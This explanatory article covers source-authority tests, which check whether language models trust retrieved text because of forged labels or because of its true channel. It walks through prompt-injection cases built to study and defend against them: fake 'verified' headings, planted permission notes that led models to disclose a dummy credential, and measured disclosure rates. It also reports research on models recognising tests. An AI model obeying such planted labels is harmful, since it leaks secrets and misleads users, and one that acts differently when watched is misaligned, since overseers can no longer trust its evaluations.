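# Source-authority tests: whether language models trust a text for its labels and position or for its true origin

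## What a language model can know about where a text came from

Source-authority tests check whether a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, trusts a text because of where it came from or because of how it looks and what it claims about itself. The model's input can combine text from the company that runs the service, the person typing, and whoever wrote the web pages and files the software has looked up. These sources do not deserve equal weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a request to transfer funds, which is routine from a manager and possibly catastrophic from a stranger. In practice, the tests matter mainly for security, because strangers can write text that ends up in a model's input. But an honest page with an outdated "official" heading can mislead a model too.

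### How an application builds the prompt

Software splits all input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The model has only this sequence and its weights, the numbers set during training, to work with. Ye and colleagues describe the sequence as a single continuous stream that contains system instructions, user questions, earlier replies, retrieved documents and the model's own written reasoning.

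An application assembles this stream, called the prompt, from several channels. The system message contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service, and the user message contains what the person typed. If the model can call tools, such as a browser or a database query, the application pastes each result into the prompt and runs the model again.

Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplies a model with documents that its training did not cover. A company, for example, stores its help pages, tickets and wiki entries in an index, usually as short passages. When a user asks a question, a search program ranks the passages by how well they match it, and a template copies the best few into the prompt with the instructions and the question. In *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, a study of how retrieved documents can pass for official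 text, Zhu (2026) notes that such systems often put questions, documents, metadata, safety labels and instructions into one natural-language prompt.

Suppose a broadband company runs a support assistant this way, and a customer asks how long she has to return a router. The index covers the company's help pages and a public forum where anyone can post. The best match is a forum post labeled in its heading as a verified internal record. It gives the return period as 90 days, but the company's real limit is 30.

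The application has a record of this post's address, the part of the index that held it, and perhaps the account that wrote it and the date. This is the post's provenance, meaning where a text actually came from, as recorded by the software that put it into the prompt. The record can be incomplete. For example, the software may record that a page came from the company wiki but not who edited it last night. Still, the record is factual, and an author cannot change it by choosing different words. Unless the template copies it into the prompt, the model receives only the passage and its impressive heading.

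A language model gets source cues, meaning anything in the prompt that it could use to infer where a text came from. These cues include headings, named authors, the markers around a passage, and the passage's position and style.

Assembling a prompt can erase the difference between trusted and retrieved text. In Zhu's notation, *S* is the trusted text that the system supplies, *D* is the retrieved text, and *R(S, D)* is the finished prompt, which is all the model receives. Suppose a company's indexing software adds the line "status: verified" above pages that staff have checked, and the template then joins everything into plain text. That line belongs to *S* when the software adds it, but to *D* when someone types it into a forum post. If the rest of the text is the same, the two prompts are identical token for token, and the model must compute identical probabilities for its answer. Better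 training cannot help, because the difference is no longer in the input. Zhu's rule for such cases is that "document-authored labels are data, not policy", but a model can apply it only if the template preserves some sign of who wrote what.

### Cues the application controls and cues anyone can write

The usual trace of a text's origin is a role tag, a special marker that software places around the text to show its channel. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool (OpenAI, 2025). The application, not the model, sets the role of each message. Providers commonly mark roles with reserved tokens that ordinary typing cannot produce, or strip imitations from incoming text, so someone writing a forum post can type the word "system" but cannot open a system message.

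The application also controls whether a passage goes into the system message, beside the user's question or into a tool result, but not how the passage is worded.

| Source cue | Who controls it | In the support example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role tag | The application | The post arrives tagged as a tool result |
| Placement | The application | The post stands after the customer's question |
| Label | Any author, or the application | The heading that calls the post a verified internal record |
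| Style | Any author | The dry phrasing of a company procedure |
| Claimed identity | Any author | A signature from the "returns team" |

Labels have two entries in the table because an application can also write them, as in the status line above. A label's wording does not show which party wrote it. Zhu assumes an attacker who can only write a page that the search might find, and cannot change the system message, the model, the search program or the user's question. Such an attacker can produce everything in the table's lower three rows.

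A model that gives a text extra weight because of its position is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. If the company puts its returns policy in the system message, that position is good evidence that the company stands behind the policy, since outsiders cannot put anything there. If a model relies more on a sentence when a test moves it from a document into the system message, the model may be behaving as its designers wanted.

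The strength of a cue depends on how often it turns up on each kind of text. In the terms of probability theory:

odds that a page is the company's, given the cue = odds before seeing the cue × (share of company pages with the cue ÷ share of outside pages with the cue)

In an invented example, half the pages in the index are the company's, and a "verified" heading appears on 40% of company pages and 1% of outside pages. A page with the heading is then 40 times as likely to be the company's as an outsider's, so a model that had learned to trust the heading would usually be right. If outsiders notice this and put the heading on 40% of their own pages, a page with the heading is equally likely to come from either source, and the heading no longer carries any information about origin. A reserved marker would remain informative because outsiders cannot copy it.

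Role tags are also limited evidence of who wrote a text, because they record the channel it came through. OpenAI describes the user role as covering "input from end users, or a catch-all for data we want to provide". If a customer pastes a stranger's email into her question, the email arrives under her tag. Developers who build on OpenAI's models may also send messages under the assistant tag that the assistant never produced. So a model that read every tag perfectly would still have to use weaker cues to work out which words in a user message are the user's own.

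### Being believed, being obeyed and granting permission

A text can have three kinds of authority, and it can have one without the others. If it has authority to be believed, the model should accept its claims. If it has authority to be obeyed, the model should follow its instructions. If it has authority to grant permission, it can make an action acceptable that would otherwise be off limits.

The forum post could contain text aimed at any of these. The 90-day return period is a claim for the model to believe. A line telling support assistants to start a refund at once is an instruction for it to obey. A note that staff have approved the release of a customer's account details contains no command, so a model that checked only for commands would miss it. If the model accepts the note, it may still hand over the details as soon as somebody asks for them.

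Even when a source is honest, its text may deserve one kind of trust and not another. A calculator's output deserves belief but contains no instructions to follow. An assistant should answer in the language a customer chooses, but it should defer less to her memory of the returns policy, and she cannot authorise access to her neighbour's account. A finding that a model "trusts" system text more than documents therefore means little unless we know whether the test measured answers, actions or disclosures.

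### What the developers prescribe

The published rules deal mostly with which instructions a model should obey. They build on the instruction hierarchy, which ranks channels for cases where their instructions conflict. Ye and colleagues trace this hierarchy to a 2024 paper by Wallace and co-authors. It usually ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. Models are meant to follow this ranking, but how well they do so is a separate question.

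OpenAI calls its version the chain of command. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers and from users, as OpenAI explained in March 2026, and the chain settles which of them apply when they clash. The October 2025 text ranks the levels as follows:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that no message can override
2. System: OpenAI's adjustable rules, including system messages
3. Developer: instructions from the company building the application
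4. User: instructions from the person using it
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override
6. No authority: assistant and tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message

Under these rules, a model collects candidate instructions from the Spec itself and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any that conflict with higher-level instructions, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. By default, instructions in quoted text, file attachments, images and tool results are not candidates, and OpenAI wants models to treat them as information. The support assistant should therefore notice that the forum post contains a request for an immediate refund, but not treat that request as a reason to start one.

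As an exception to this default, someone higher up can delegate authority to a text that otherwise has none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer includes a customer's quoted preferences and tells the assistant to use them for style only. In the quotation, the customer asks for a set phrase at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount they might want. The correct reply uses the phrase but refuses the free shipping, because the developer gave the quotation authority only over style.

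Users can also delegate authority without saying so. When a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects it to follow the project's instruction files, even though they arrive as tool results. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list this as a clarification made in October 2025. The model should ignore tool instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and say so. An instruction file in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. A model can make these distinctions only if the application gives it the text's location, so OpenAI advises developers to tell the model enough about each tool to judge its trustworthiness.

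One of the examples shows that correct provenance may not be enough reason to follow a text. A user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but someone has tampered with the page. It is still the page the user meant and delegated authority to, but OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask because the page now includes steps that would weaken security.

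The October 2025 text is strict about permission. An assistant carrying out a longer task must keep to an agreed scope, and only the original user or developer can widen it. A retrieved page that reports somebody's approval cannot. The text gives much less attention to what an assistant should believe. The ranking determines which instruction the support assistant should follow, but not whether it should believe 30 days or 90.

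OpenAI published the current version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, this version reorganises the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the section on this first value contains an updated chain of command and a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar", though he was judging the whole document and not the rule for untrusted text in particular.

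Anthropic takes a similar position on obedience in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, and gives more guidance on belief. Under the constitution, Claude should treat any instructions in conversational inputs, which include tool results, documents and search results, as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply follow them, but should take their presence into account when acting on the guidance of the parties it answers to, which are Anthropic, the business deploying Claude and the user. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from low-quality websites.

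Both companies base their rules on where a text came from, but a model has to use cues to apply them. For the forum post, the tool tag indicates the true channel, while the heading suggests a false source. Ye and colleagues argue that in such conflicts models often go by how a text sounds, but a ranking of channels works only if the model recognises the channel. The tests therefore create this conflict on purpose to see whether the model follows the cues or the text's true origin.

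## How a test of source authority is designed

Researchers study source authority with behavioural probes, in which they change a source cue in the prompt and measure how the model's output changes. The forum post about router returns could be used as test material almost unchanged. If the model replies 90 days instead of the company's 30, that figure very probably comes from the post. A tester can delete the "verified" heading, run the prompt again and see whether the model still replies 90.

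### Building a matched contrast

The tester must first decide which kind of authority to measure, because belief, obedience and permission show up differently in the output. A test of belief usually plants a wrong answer, since a model that gives the right one may already have known it. A test of obedience can plant a harmless instruction that is easy to check, such as ending the reply with a particular word. To test permission, Zhu placed a made-up credential in a retrieved document, told the model in the system text not to reveal such values, and counted the replies that reproduced all or part of it. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that act by calling tools. They recorded which tool a model chose and what it filled in, such as the recipient of an email, and computed log-odds scores, which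 can detect a shift too small to change the action.

Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, built a belief test from 500 items of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with ten options. For each question, they picked one wrong option at random and wrote a sentence stating that it was the answer. They put a label such as "Reference" or "Example" before the sentence and ended every prompt with the same instruction to give only the option letter. They then repeated each question with a different label and counted how often the model chose the planted option under each label.

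The planted wrong option stays the same in every version of a question because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A label paired with the more tempting ones would seem more influential than it is. The wording of the claim and its place in the prompt stay fixed for the same reason.

A matched contrast uses prompts that are identical except for one source cue, but it is hard to change only the cue. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, told models that various people had picked a certain wrong option. In their English prompts, the expert and the majority "chose" it, but the student "guessed" it. Ravikiran and Vohra point out that a model that follows the expert more than the student may be responding to the verb rather than the person, so they base their main comparison on the expert and the majority. Using several wordings for each source would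 be better still, because with only one, the effect of the source can't be separated from the effect of the wording.

### What each control rules out

If the "verified" heading raises the adoption rate (the share of trials in which the model gives the planted answer), the model may have treated the heading as a sign of authority. There are also more mundane explanations, and each control rules out one of them. The wording in this table is invented.

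| Control | Example | Explanation it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cue | The claim without a heading | The model gives the planted answer anyway |
| Nonsense label | "Blorvat:" | Anything shaped like a label has this effect |
| Neutral metadata | "Last edited: Tuesday" | Any information about the document has this effect |
| Negated label | "Status: not verified" | The word "verified" has this effect whatever the sentence means |
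| Quoted label | A remark that some pages carry the heading "Status: verified" | The phrase has this effect even when nobody applies it to the claim |

Studies differ in what they remove to make the no-cue version. Zhu and colleagues use one version without the label and another without the label or the claim, so they can measure the effect of each separately. In Ravikiran and Vohra's prompts, a single sentence names both the source and the answer, so comparing their expert prompt with their no-cue prompt measures the combined effect of the expert and the planted answer. Isolating the source's effect in these prompts requires comparing two different sources.

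A nonsense label is worth including because even a meaningless label sometimes sways a model. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, a small open model, adopted the planted answer more often after a made-up word than after no label at all (88.4% against 73.4%). A tester who had tried only "Reference" on this model might have attributed any increase to the word's meaning. In Zhu's disclosure test on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, the label's meaning clearly mattered. The model revealed the credential in 68.0% of baseline runs, 69.0% with a nonsense label and 91.5% with a label stating that disclosure was allowed.

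A label forbidding quotation left the rate at 67.0%, so merely mentioning disclosure was not enough to raise it. When a negated label does lower a rate, the result is hard to interpret, because "Do not quote" is itself an instruction, and a model that follows it is still giving the document some authority. Quoting a label also adds words and punctuation, which may themselves affect the rate.

Another useful control is an irrelevant sentence about as long as the cue. Models sometimes change their answers when a prompt gets longer, and some will switch to the planted option by chance. Ravikiran and Vohra included such a sentence but did not report how often it changed a correct answer to the planted option, so their smallest effects, around 1%, can't be compared with a measured noise level. They also ran versions in which the source named the correct option. These help show whether a model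 that resists wrong claims is simply ignoring sources, since such a model would gain nothing when the source is right.

### Counting adopted answers

The basic measure is the raw adoption rate:

adoption rate = planted answers given under the cue ÷ valid answers given under the cue

This counts some questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. A stricter version keeps only the items that the model answered correctly without the cue:

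conditioned adoption rate = items answered correctly without the cue and with the planted answer under it ÷ items answered correctly without the cue and validly under it

In an invented example, a tester has 200 general-knowledge questions and chooses one wrong answer to plant for each. Cue A attributes the planted answer to an encyclopedia, and cue B to a forum user. The model answers 150 questions correctly without a cue, and every answer is valid. Under cue A, it gives the planted answer to 60 questions, so the raw adoption rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. Only 30 of those 60 are questions it first got right, so the conditioned rate is 30 ÷ 150, or 20%. Under cue B, it switches to the planted answer on 14 of the 150, a conditioned rate of 9.3%.

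The two measures can differ widely in real data. Ravikiran and Vohra report a raw rate of 21.4% and a conditioned rate of 10.1% for GPT-5.4. Conditioning is also imperfect, because a correct answer does not prove knowledge. With ten options, a blind guess is right one time in ten, and the cue can easily change a guessed answer. A tester could ask each question several times without the cue, in different words, and keep only the items that the model gets right every time.

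A third measure is the lift over baseline:

lift = rate with the cue − rate at baseline

If the model in the example gives the planted answer to 12 of the 200 questions without any cue, its baseline rate is 6% and the lift from cue A is 24 percentage points. Zhu measures lift in disclosure by comparing each cued prompt with one that has the same safety instruction, task and credential but no added label. Lift is a net figure, so if a cue makes the model adopt some planted answers and abandon others, the two changes partly cancel out.

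Whether cue A really beats cue B is a question about pairs, because the same 150 items appear under both:

| | Planted answer under B | Another answer under B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Planted answer under A** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Another answer under A** | 4 | 116 | 120 |
| **Total** | 14 | 136 | 150 |

The 10 items adopted under both cues and the 116 adopted under neither say nothing about which cue is stronger. That leaves 24 discordant pairs, on which the cues had different results. If the cues were equally strong, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test computes how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

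p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] ÷ 2ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of discordant pairs, *k* is the smaller of the two counts, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. A result above 1, which an even split can produce, counts as 1. With *n* = 24 and *k* = 4, the sum in brackets is 1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626 = 12,951. Doubling it and dividing by 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, gives a p-value of about 0.0015. Equally strong cues would produce a split at least this uneven about 15 times in 10,000. A standard test that ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of answers as coming from different questions would give about 0.009.

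A p-value does not measure the size of an effect, so the tester should also report the difference in rates, here 10.7 points. With enough items, p-values can become extremely small. Zhu and colleagues had one comparison with 421 discordant pairs on one side and none on the other, for which the formula gives about 4 × 10⁻¹²⁷. The test also assumes that the items are independent, and ten questions about the same web page are not. Liao and colleagues score three parts of each task, so they calculate their uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.

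### Crossing the true channel with the claimed source

None of these measures shows whether a model responded to where a text came from or only to what the prompt said about its source. For that, the tester has to vary the two separately. In the support example, the tester could put the 90-day claim either in the system message or on a retrieved page, and attribute it either to the company's returns team or to a forum user. Every version would also include an ordinary help page with the 30-day limit. This gives four cells, and the adoption rates could form several patterns:

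| System message, returns team | System message, forum user | Retrieved page, returns team | Retrieved page, forum user | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Low | Low | The model goes by the channel |
| High | Low | High | Low | The model goes by the claimed source |
| High | Low | Low | Low | The model needs both to be good |
| High | High | High | Low | Either one is enough |
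| Same | Same | Same | Same | Neither matters, or the rates had no room to move |

Real rates will rarely be this clear-cut. If the four cells came out at 80%, 50%, 40% and 10%, the model would be using both cues independently, because the system message would add 40 points whichever source the text named, and naming the returns team would add 30 points in either channel.

The desirable pattern depends on the kind of authority. For obedience, under the developers' published rules, a model should go by the channel unless someone has delegated authority. For belief, a sensible model might well accept the figure only when the system message attributes it to the returns team. If the company's system message attributes the figure to a forum user, the model has good evidence that it came from one and therefore has reason to doubt it. A low acceptance rate in that cell does not mean that the model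 has ignored the channel.

To vary the true channel, the tester must send the text through the application's real channels, so that it arrives with the role tag and position each one produces. Typing "system message" above a paragraph in the user's question changes only the claimed source. Switching channels can change the tag and position together, so the tester needs more versions of the prompt to separate their effects. Because the model sees only the prompt, the test can at best show that the model uses the cues that outsiders cannot forge.

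Many studies vary only a written statement of source. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, attribute the same wrong answer either to a verified source or to a user who claims expertise. Liao and colleagues cross a written source status (trusted or untrusted) with whether the claim supports or competes with the correct action. They describe the written status as a "controlled proxy for source authority" and not a real retrieval or tool channel. In both studies the true origin never changes, because the testers wrote the claim into every prompt. A model that relied only on labels could therefore produce the same results as one that also tracked channels. Zhu comes closer to separating labels from channels by placing the same authority claim in system text and in a document, but does not vary which source the claim names.

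### What can distort the results

A test can detect a cue's effect only if the baseline leaves room for one. In one of Zhu's retrieval tests, GLM-4.7 disclosed the credential in 99.0% of baseline runs and at most 99.5% of runs with a label, while GPT-5.5 went from 0.0% to 0.5%. These half-point increases don't show that either model ignores labels, because GLM-4.7 was already disclosing the credential in nearly every run and GPT-5.5 was refusing in nearly every run.

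Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, a study of how models' own values bias their answers, use a correction that would help here. They assume that an influence affects some share of trials, that an affected trial always gives the expected result, and that the other trials behave as they would at baseline. Then:

share of trials affected = lift ÷ (1 − baseline rate)

Zhu's Qwen3.5-397B rose from 68.0% to 91.5%, a lift of 23.5 points. Only 32% of trials had room to change, so the estimated share is 73%. This correction becomes useless when the starting rate is close to 100%. For GLM-4.7 it would give 50%, based on a single extra disclosure if the model had Zhu's usual 200 runs per condition.

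A test can also miss an effect when the cue is too far from the claim. For example, a retrieval system that splits a document may put a label in a different passage from the text it describes. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Zhu measured disclosure rates of up to 47.0% in a pipeline that searched by meaning, but no more than 3.0% in one that searched paragraphs by keyword. The baseline was 0.0% in both. Zhu thinks that splitting the text into paragraphs probably separated the label from the credential. Someone who looked only at the replies could have mistaken the low rate for resistance. Researchers who save the final prompt can check whether the cue was included and where it appeared.

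The question at the end of the prompt also affects the results. The effects Zhu found were strongest when the task asked for an exact copy of a configuration line, and models could often avoid disclosure when a summary was enough. The answer format can matter just as much. When Zhu and colleagues removed the option letters and asked for a short phrase, adoption of the unlabeled claim fell from 72.4% to 15.2%, though adoption stayed high when the claim was labeled "Reference". An adoption rate therefore applies only to the task and format tested, and rates from differently worded tasks are not comparable.

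Scoring errors are less visible. Betley and colleagues used a second model to extract estimates from replies, and discovered late in the project that it often refused to classify a bare number on one question. The question asked for a figure in days, but they had not given the scoring model that unit. Short free-text answers are harder to score than option letters, and Zhu and colleagues checked 200 of theirs by hand. The automatic and manual scores agreed in 87.5% of cases, and correcting the errors changed no adoption rate by more than 0.6 points.

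A test also needs a rule for refusals and unreadable answers. Ravikiran and Vohra leave them out of the denominator, but 11.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to the four misleading source cues were invalid, so this choice affects the result. In the invented example, suppose that 15 of the 120 answers that did not adopt the planted option under cue A had been refusals. The conditioned rate would be 22% if the refusals were left out, 20% if they counted as resistance and 30% if they counted as adoption. Reporting this range takes little extra work.

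Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found that Qwen3.5-27B remarked in its reasoning that it was looking at a test question on 34.5% of items from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on six open models. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance, although at least 93.9% of the model's outputs showed no sign of recognising a test. The probes may have picked up differences in topic and style between the two sets of prompts, so this result does not prove that the models recognised the tests. Still, the absence of a remark is weak evidence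 that a model did not notice a test.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which recognition shifted safety-related behaviour, and another in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on answers. In a source-authority test, a model might see the planted claim as a trick and resist it, or see it as part of the exercise and go along with it. Kumar and Chopra expect resistance, and chose free-form answers partly because multiple-choice questions look like a benchmark, but they did not test this reasoning.

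A matched contrast gives some protection against the effects of a model recognizing the test, because both versions look equally like a test. The difference between the two rates stays the same if recognition raises or lowers both by the same amount, but not if it changes how the model responds to the cue itself, for example by making it less likely to follow experts in particular. Controls can also make a test easier to recognize. The filler sentence in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit was meant to be irrelevant, but it says that the question comes from an evaluation set. Accuracy hardly changed, at 49.9% of valid answers with the sentence and 49.2% of all answers without it, but a remark about something other than testing would have made a cleaner control.

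## The same authority claim in system text, documents and quotations

To test whether a model goes by a text's true channel, a tester can put the same claim in different channels. Zhu did this in June 2026, in an experiment labeled M1. It builds on the disclosure test described earlier, in which the system text forbids the model to reveal a dummy credential string in a document. Zhu added a claim of authority that made copying the string seem legitimate. The claim appeared in the system text in one condition, as a direct statement in the document in another, and only as a quotation in the document in a third. The string and the task stayed the same.

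The note approving the release of a customer's account details could appear in the company's instructions to the support assistant or in the forum post. Under the developers' published rules, only the note in the company's instructions should have authority to grant permission.

Zhu ran 200 trials per condition on DeepSeek V4 Pro and on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Low. "Low" is probably a setting that limits how much the model reasons before it answers. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists this setting for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each percentage is the share of trials in which the model disclosed the string.

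| Condition | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, no claim | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claim in system text | 15.0% | 87.0% |
| Claim in the document | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Claim quoted in the document | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral metadata in the document | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Negated: the document forbids disclosure | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claim in the document, with the source boundary stated | 0.5% | 0.0% |

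In the last condition, the prompt also said that labels inside documents are data and cannot change the system's policy. A rate of 0.5% is one disclosure out of 200, and 0 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%, so the small differences in the lower rows don't show that those conditions differ.

The large differences on DeepSeek are not due to chance. The document's claim led to 50 disclosures, compared with at most one in each of the baseline and other document conditions, and Zhu's paired tests give p-values below 10⁻¹³ for these comparisons. Zhu lists no test comparing the system claim, which led to 30 disclosures, with the document claim, but the two counts limit how high the p-value of a McNemar test could be. It would be highest if no trial led to disclosure under both claims, which would leave 80 discordant pairs, split 50 to 30, and a p-value of about 0.03.

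### What the two patterns suggest

Gemini's results are consistent with the model tracking the channel a claim comes through. It disclosed the string in 174 of 200 trials when the claim appeared in the system text, and in none when it appeared in the document. Given the high rate with system text, a general refusal to copy anything that looks like a credential can't explain the zeros.

The 87% result is not clearly a failure. The rule against disclosure and the claim of authority both came from the system text, so they had equal rank, and a company may make exceptions to its own rules. A designer might still want the model to stop and ask when the two conflict.

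The result does not show which cue Gemini used to recognise the system text. Zhu's threat model does not assume a separate structured channel that the model can reliably tell apart from documents. Gemini may have relied on the claim's position or on the wording around it. If it relied on the wording, the protection would be weaker, because outsiders can imitate that wording.

DeepSeek disclosed the string more often when the claim appeared in the document than when it appeared in the system text. A model that let only system text grant permission would have stayed near 0% when the claim was in the document. DeepSeek's results therefore do not fit a model that tracks the channel, at least not in the direction that developers want.

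Quoting the claim reduced DeepSeek's disclosure from 25.0% to 0.0%, although both versions arrived in a document. DeepSeek was therefore not simply reacting to authoritative words. Philosophers of language distinguish between using a sentence, which commits the speaker to it, and mentioning it, which does not. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies this distinction to tests of language models and recommends that a test item with a quotation identify whose words are quoted, how far the model is committed to them, and whether the task is to report the words or act on them. DeepSeek apparently responded to some difference of this kind, but that does not protect against a dishonest author, who can leave out the quotation marks. The quoted condition adds little for Gemini, because the direct claim in the document had no effect on it.

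One possible reason for DeepSeek's pattern is the way its prompts mark system text. In the V4 prompt format that DeepSeek describes, user and assistant turns each begin with their own marker, and tool results go inside user messages, between tags. System text has no such marker and comes straight after the token that opens the conversation. The model may therefore have learned a weaker distinction between system text and the rest. Zhu did not test this explanation, and it does not fully account for the pattern. Outsiders still cannot write in that first position, so the model has enough information to identify system text. A weak distinction should also produce similar rates for system and document claims, not a higher rate for documents.

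### Was the claim in the document simply closer to the string?

Moving a claim from the system text into the document also moves it closer to the string. Perhaps DeepSeek disclosed more often under the document's claim because a permission has more effect when it is near the string it applies to. If so, the claim's source would play no part in the difference.

In the retrieval results mentioned earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro's disclosure rate peaked at 47.0% in the pipeline that searched by meaning but at 3.0% in the keyword pipeline, where Zhu suspects that splitting the text had separated the label from the string.

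However, the keyword pipeline also lowered disclosure in prompts with no added label, where there was nothing to separate from the string. In these prompts, Qwen3.5-397B disclosed the string in 87.0% of runs with the meaning-based pipeline and 54.0% with the keyword pipeline. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a sibling of V4 Pro, the figures were 100.0% and 69.5%. In some keyword runs, the string may never have reached the model.

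A model can't copy a string it has not received, so the string must have been in the prompt in at least 69.5% of Flash's keyword runs. If V4 Pro received the same passages, missing strings alone would have reduced its 47.0% to roughly 33%. It fell to 3.0%, so most of the drop must have another explanation. The separation of the label from the string is a reasonable explanation.

Closeness to the string is not enough by itself, though. In M1, the quoted claim and the neutral metadata were in the same document as the string and had almost no effect. Closeness isn't necessary either, because the more distant system claim still led to disclosure in 15.0% of DeepSeek's trials and was the only claim that worked on Gemini. Being near the string may still strengthen an asserted permission, which could explain DeepSeek's ten-point difference between document and system text. M1 doesn't test this,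 but a tester could do so by keeping the claim in a document and moving it to the far end of a long page or into a second document.

A study of another model shows how much the result can depend on which kinds of message are compared. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested belief by moving a false claim between kinds of message and measuring whether Claude Opus 5 relied on it. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an invented item, or abstain. Claude gave a wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained that code, and in none of the 22 scorable trials when an earlier assistant message did. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 for the tool result and 0 of 24 for the assistant message.

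This result does not establish that the tool channel has more authority, because the comparison changed several things together, including the role, the position and whether the message answered a request to retrieve a record. Bronder then ran a stricter comparison, in which the first message announced two records and the final user turn contained both, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text. Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result named the item and in all 60 when the ordinary text did. Both rates are too close to 100% to show which has more influence, but Claude clearly believed plain text without the tool channel.

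M1 has a similar weakness because system text and document text differ in more than their origin, even though Zhu kept the meaning of the claim fixed. Gemini's 87-point gap looks too large for these other differences to explain, but the 58-point gap in Bronder's first study disappeared when the comparison changed.

### Which labels had an effect

M1 used one kind of claim. In another experiment, Zhu kept the label inside the document and varied the label's claim. The clearest results came from Qwen3.5-397B. The right-hand column applies the previous section's correction for a high baseline.

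| Label in the document | Disclosure rate | Estimated share of trials affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 68.0% | – |
| Disclosure is allowed | 91.5% | 73% |
| Text is an administrator's procedure | 85.5% | 55% |
| Text is a trusted reference | 83.5% | 48% |
| Nonsense label | 69.0% | 3% |
| Do not quote | 67.0% | none |

The labels that worked either gave permission explicitly or claimed a status that might imply it. Qwen usually disclosed the string even without these labels, but it withheld the string much less often when they were present.

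Gemini reacted to fewer labels. Most of them, including the one that allowed disclosure, produced rates of 0% to 1%. The exception was a note calling the text official, which produced a rate of 13.5%. Explicit permission had the largest effect on Qwen, so a tester who tried only one kind of label could easily misjudge one of the two models.

The official note also makes M1's zeros for Gemini look less secure. In three other experiments in the same paper, an official label inside a document raised Gemini's disclosure rate from 0% to 10.5%, 14.0% and 17.0%. Gemini therefore does not always judge an authority claim by its channel, although it did with the claim and prompt in M1.

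### Stating the boundary compared with a general warning

Zhu compared several ways of telling DeepSeek V4 Pro which text came from the system and which from a document, so that it wouldn't mistake a document's labels for the system's. The average disclosure rate across the labeled conditions was 20.67% with the original prompt, 13.17% with a general warning, and 4.00% with delimiters around the untrusted document. It fell to 0.17% with an explicit statement of the boundary between system and document text, and to 0.00% with a prompt laid out as trusted instructions followed by untrusted data.

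The warning told the model to be careful but did not specify which labels carry authority. With the warning, Qwen's average disclosure rose from 85.4% to 93.5%. Zhu suggests that the warning may have drawn attention to the sensitive text.

Stating the boundary worked well on some models and hardly at all on others. These figures come from the pipeline that searched by meaning:

| Model | No added label | Highest rate with a label | Boundary stated |
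| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 90.0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.5, the sixth model, stayed at 0.5% or below in all three conditions.

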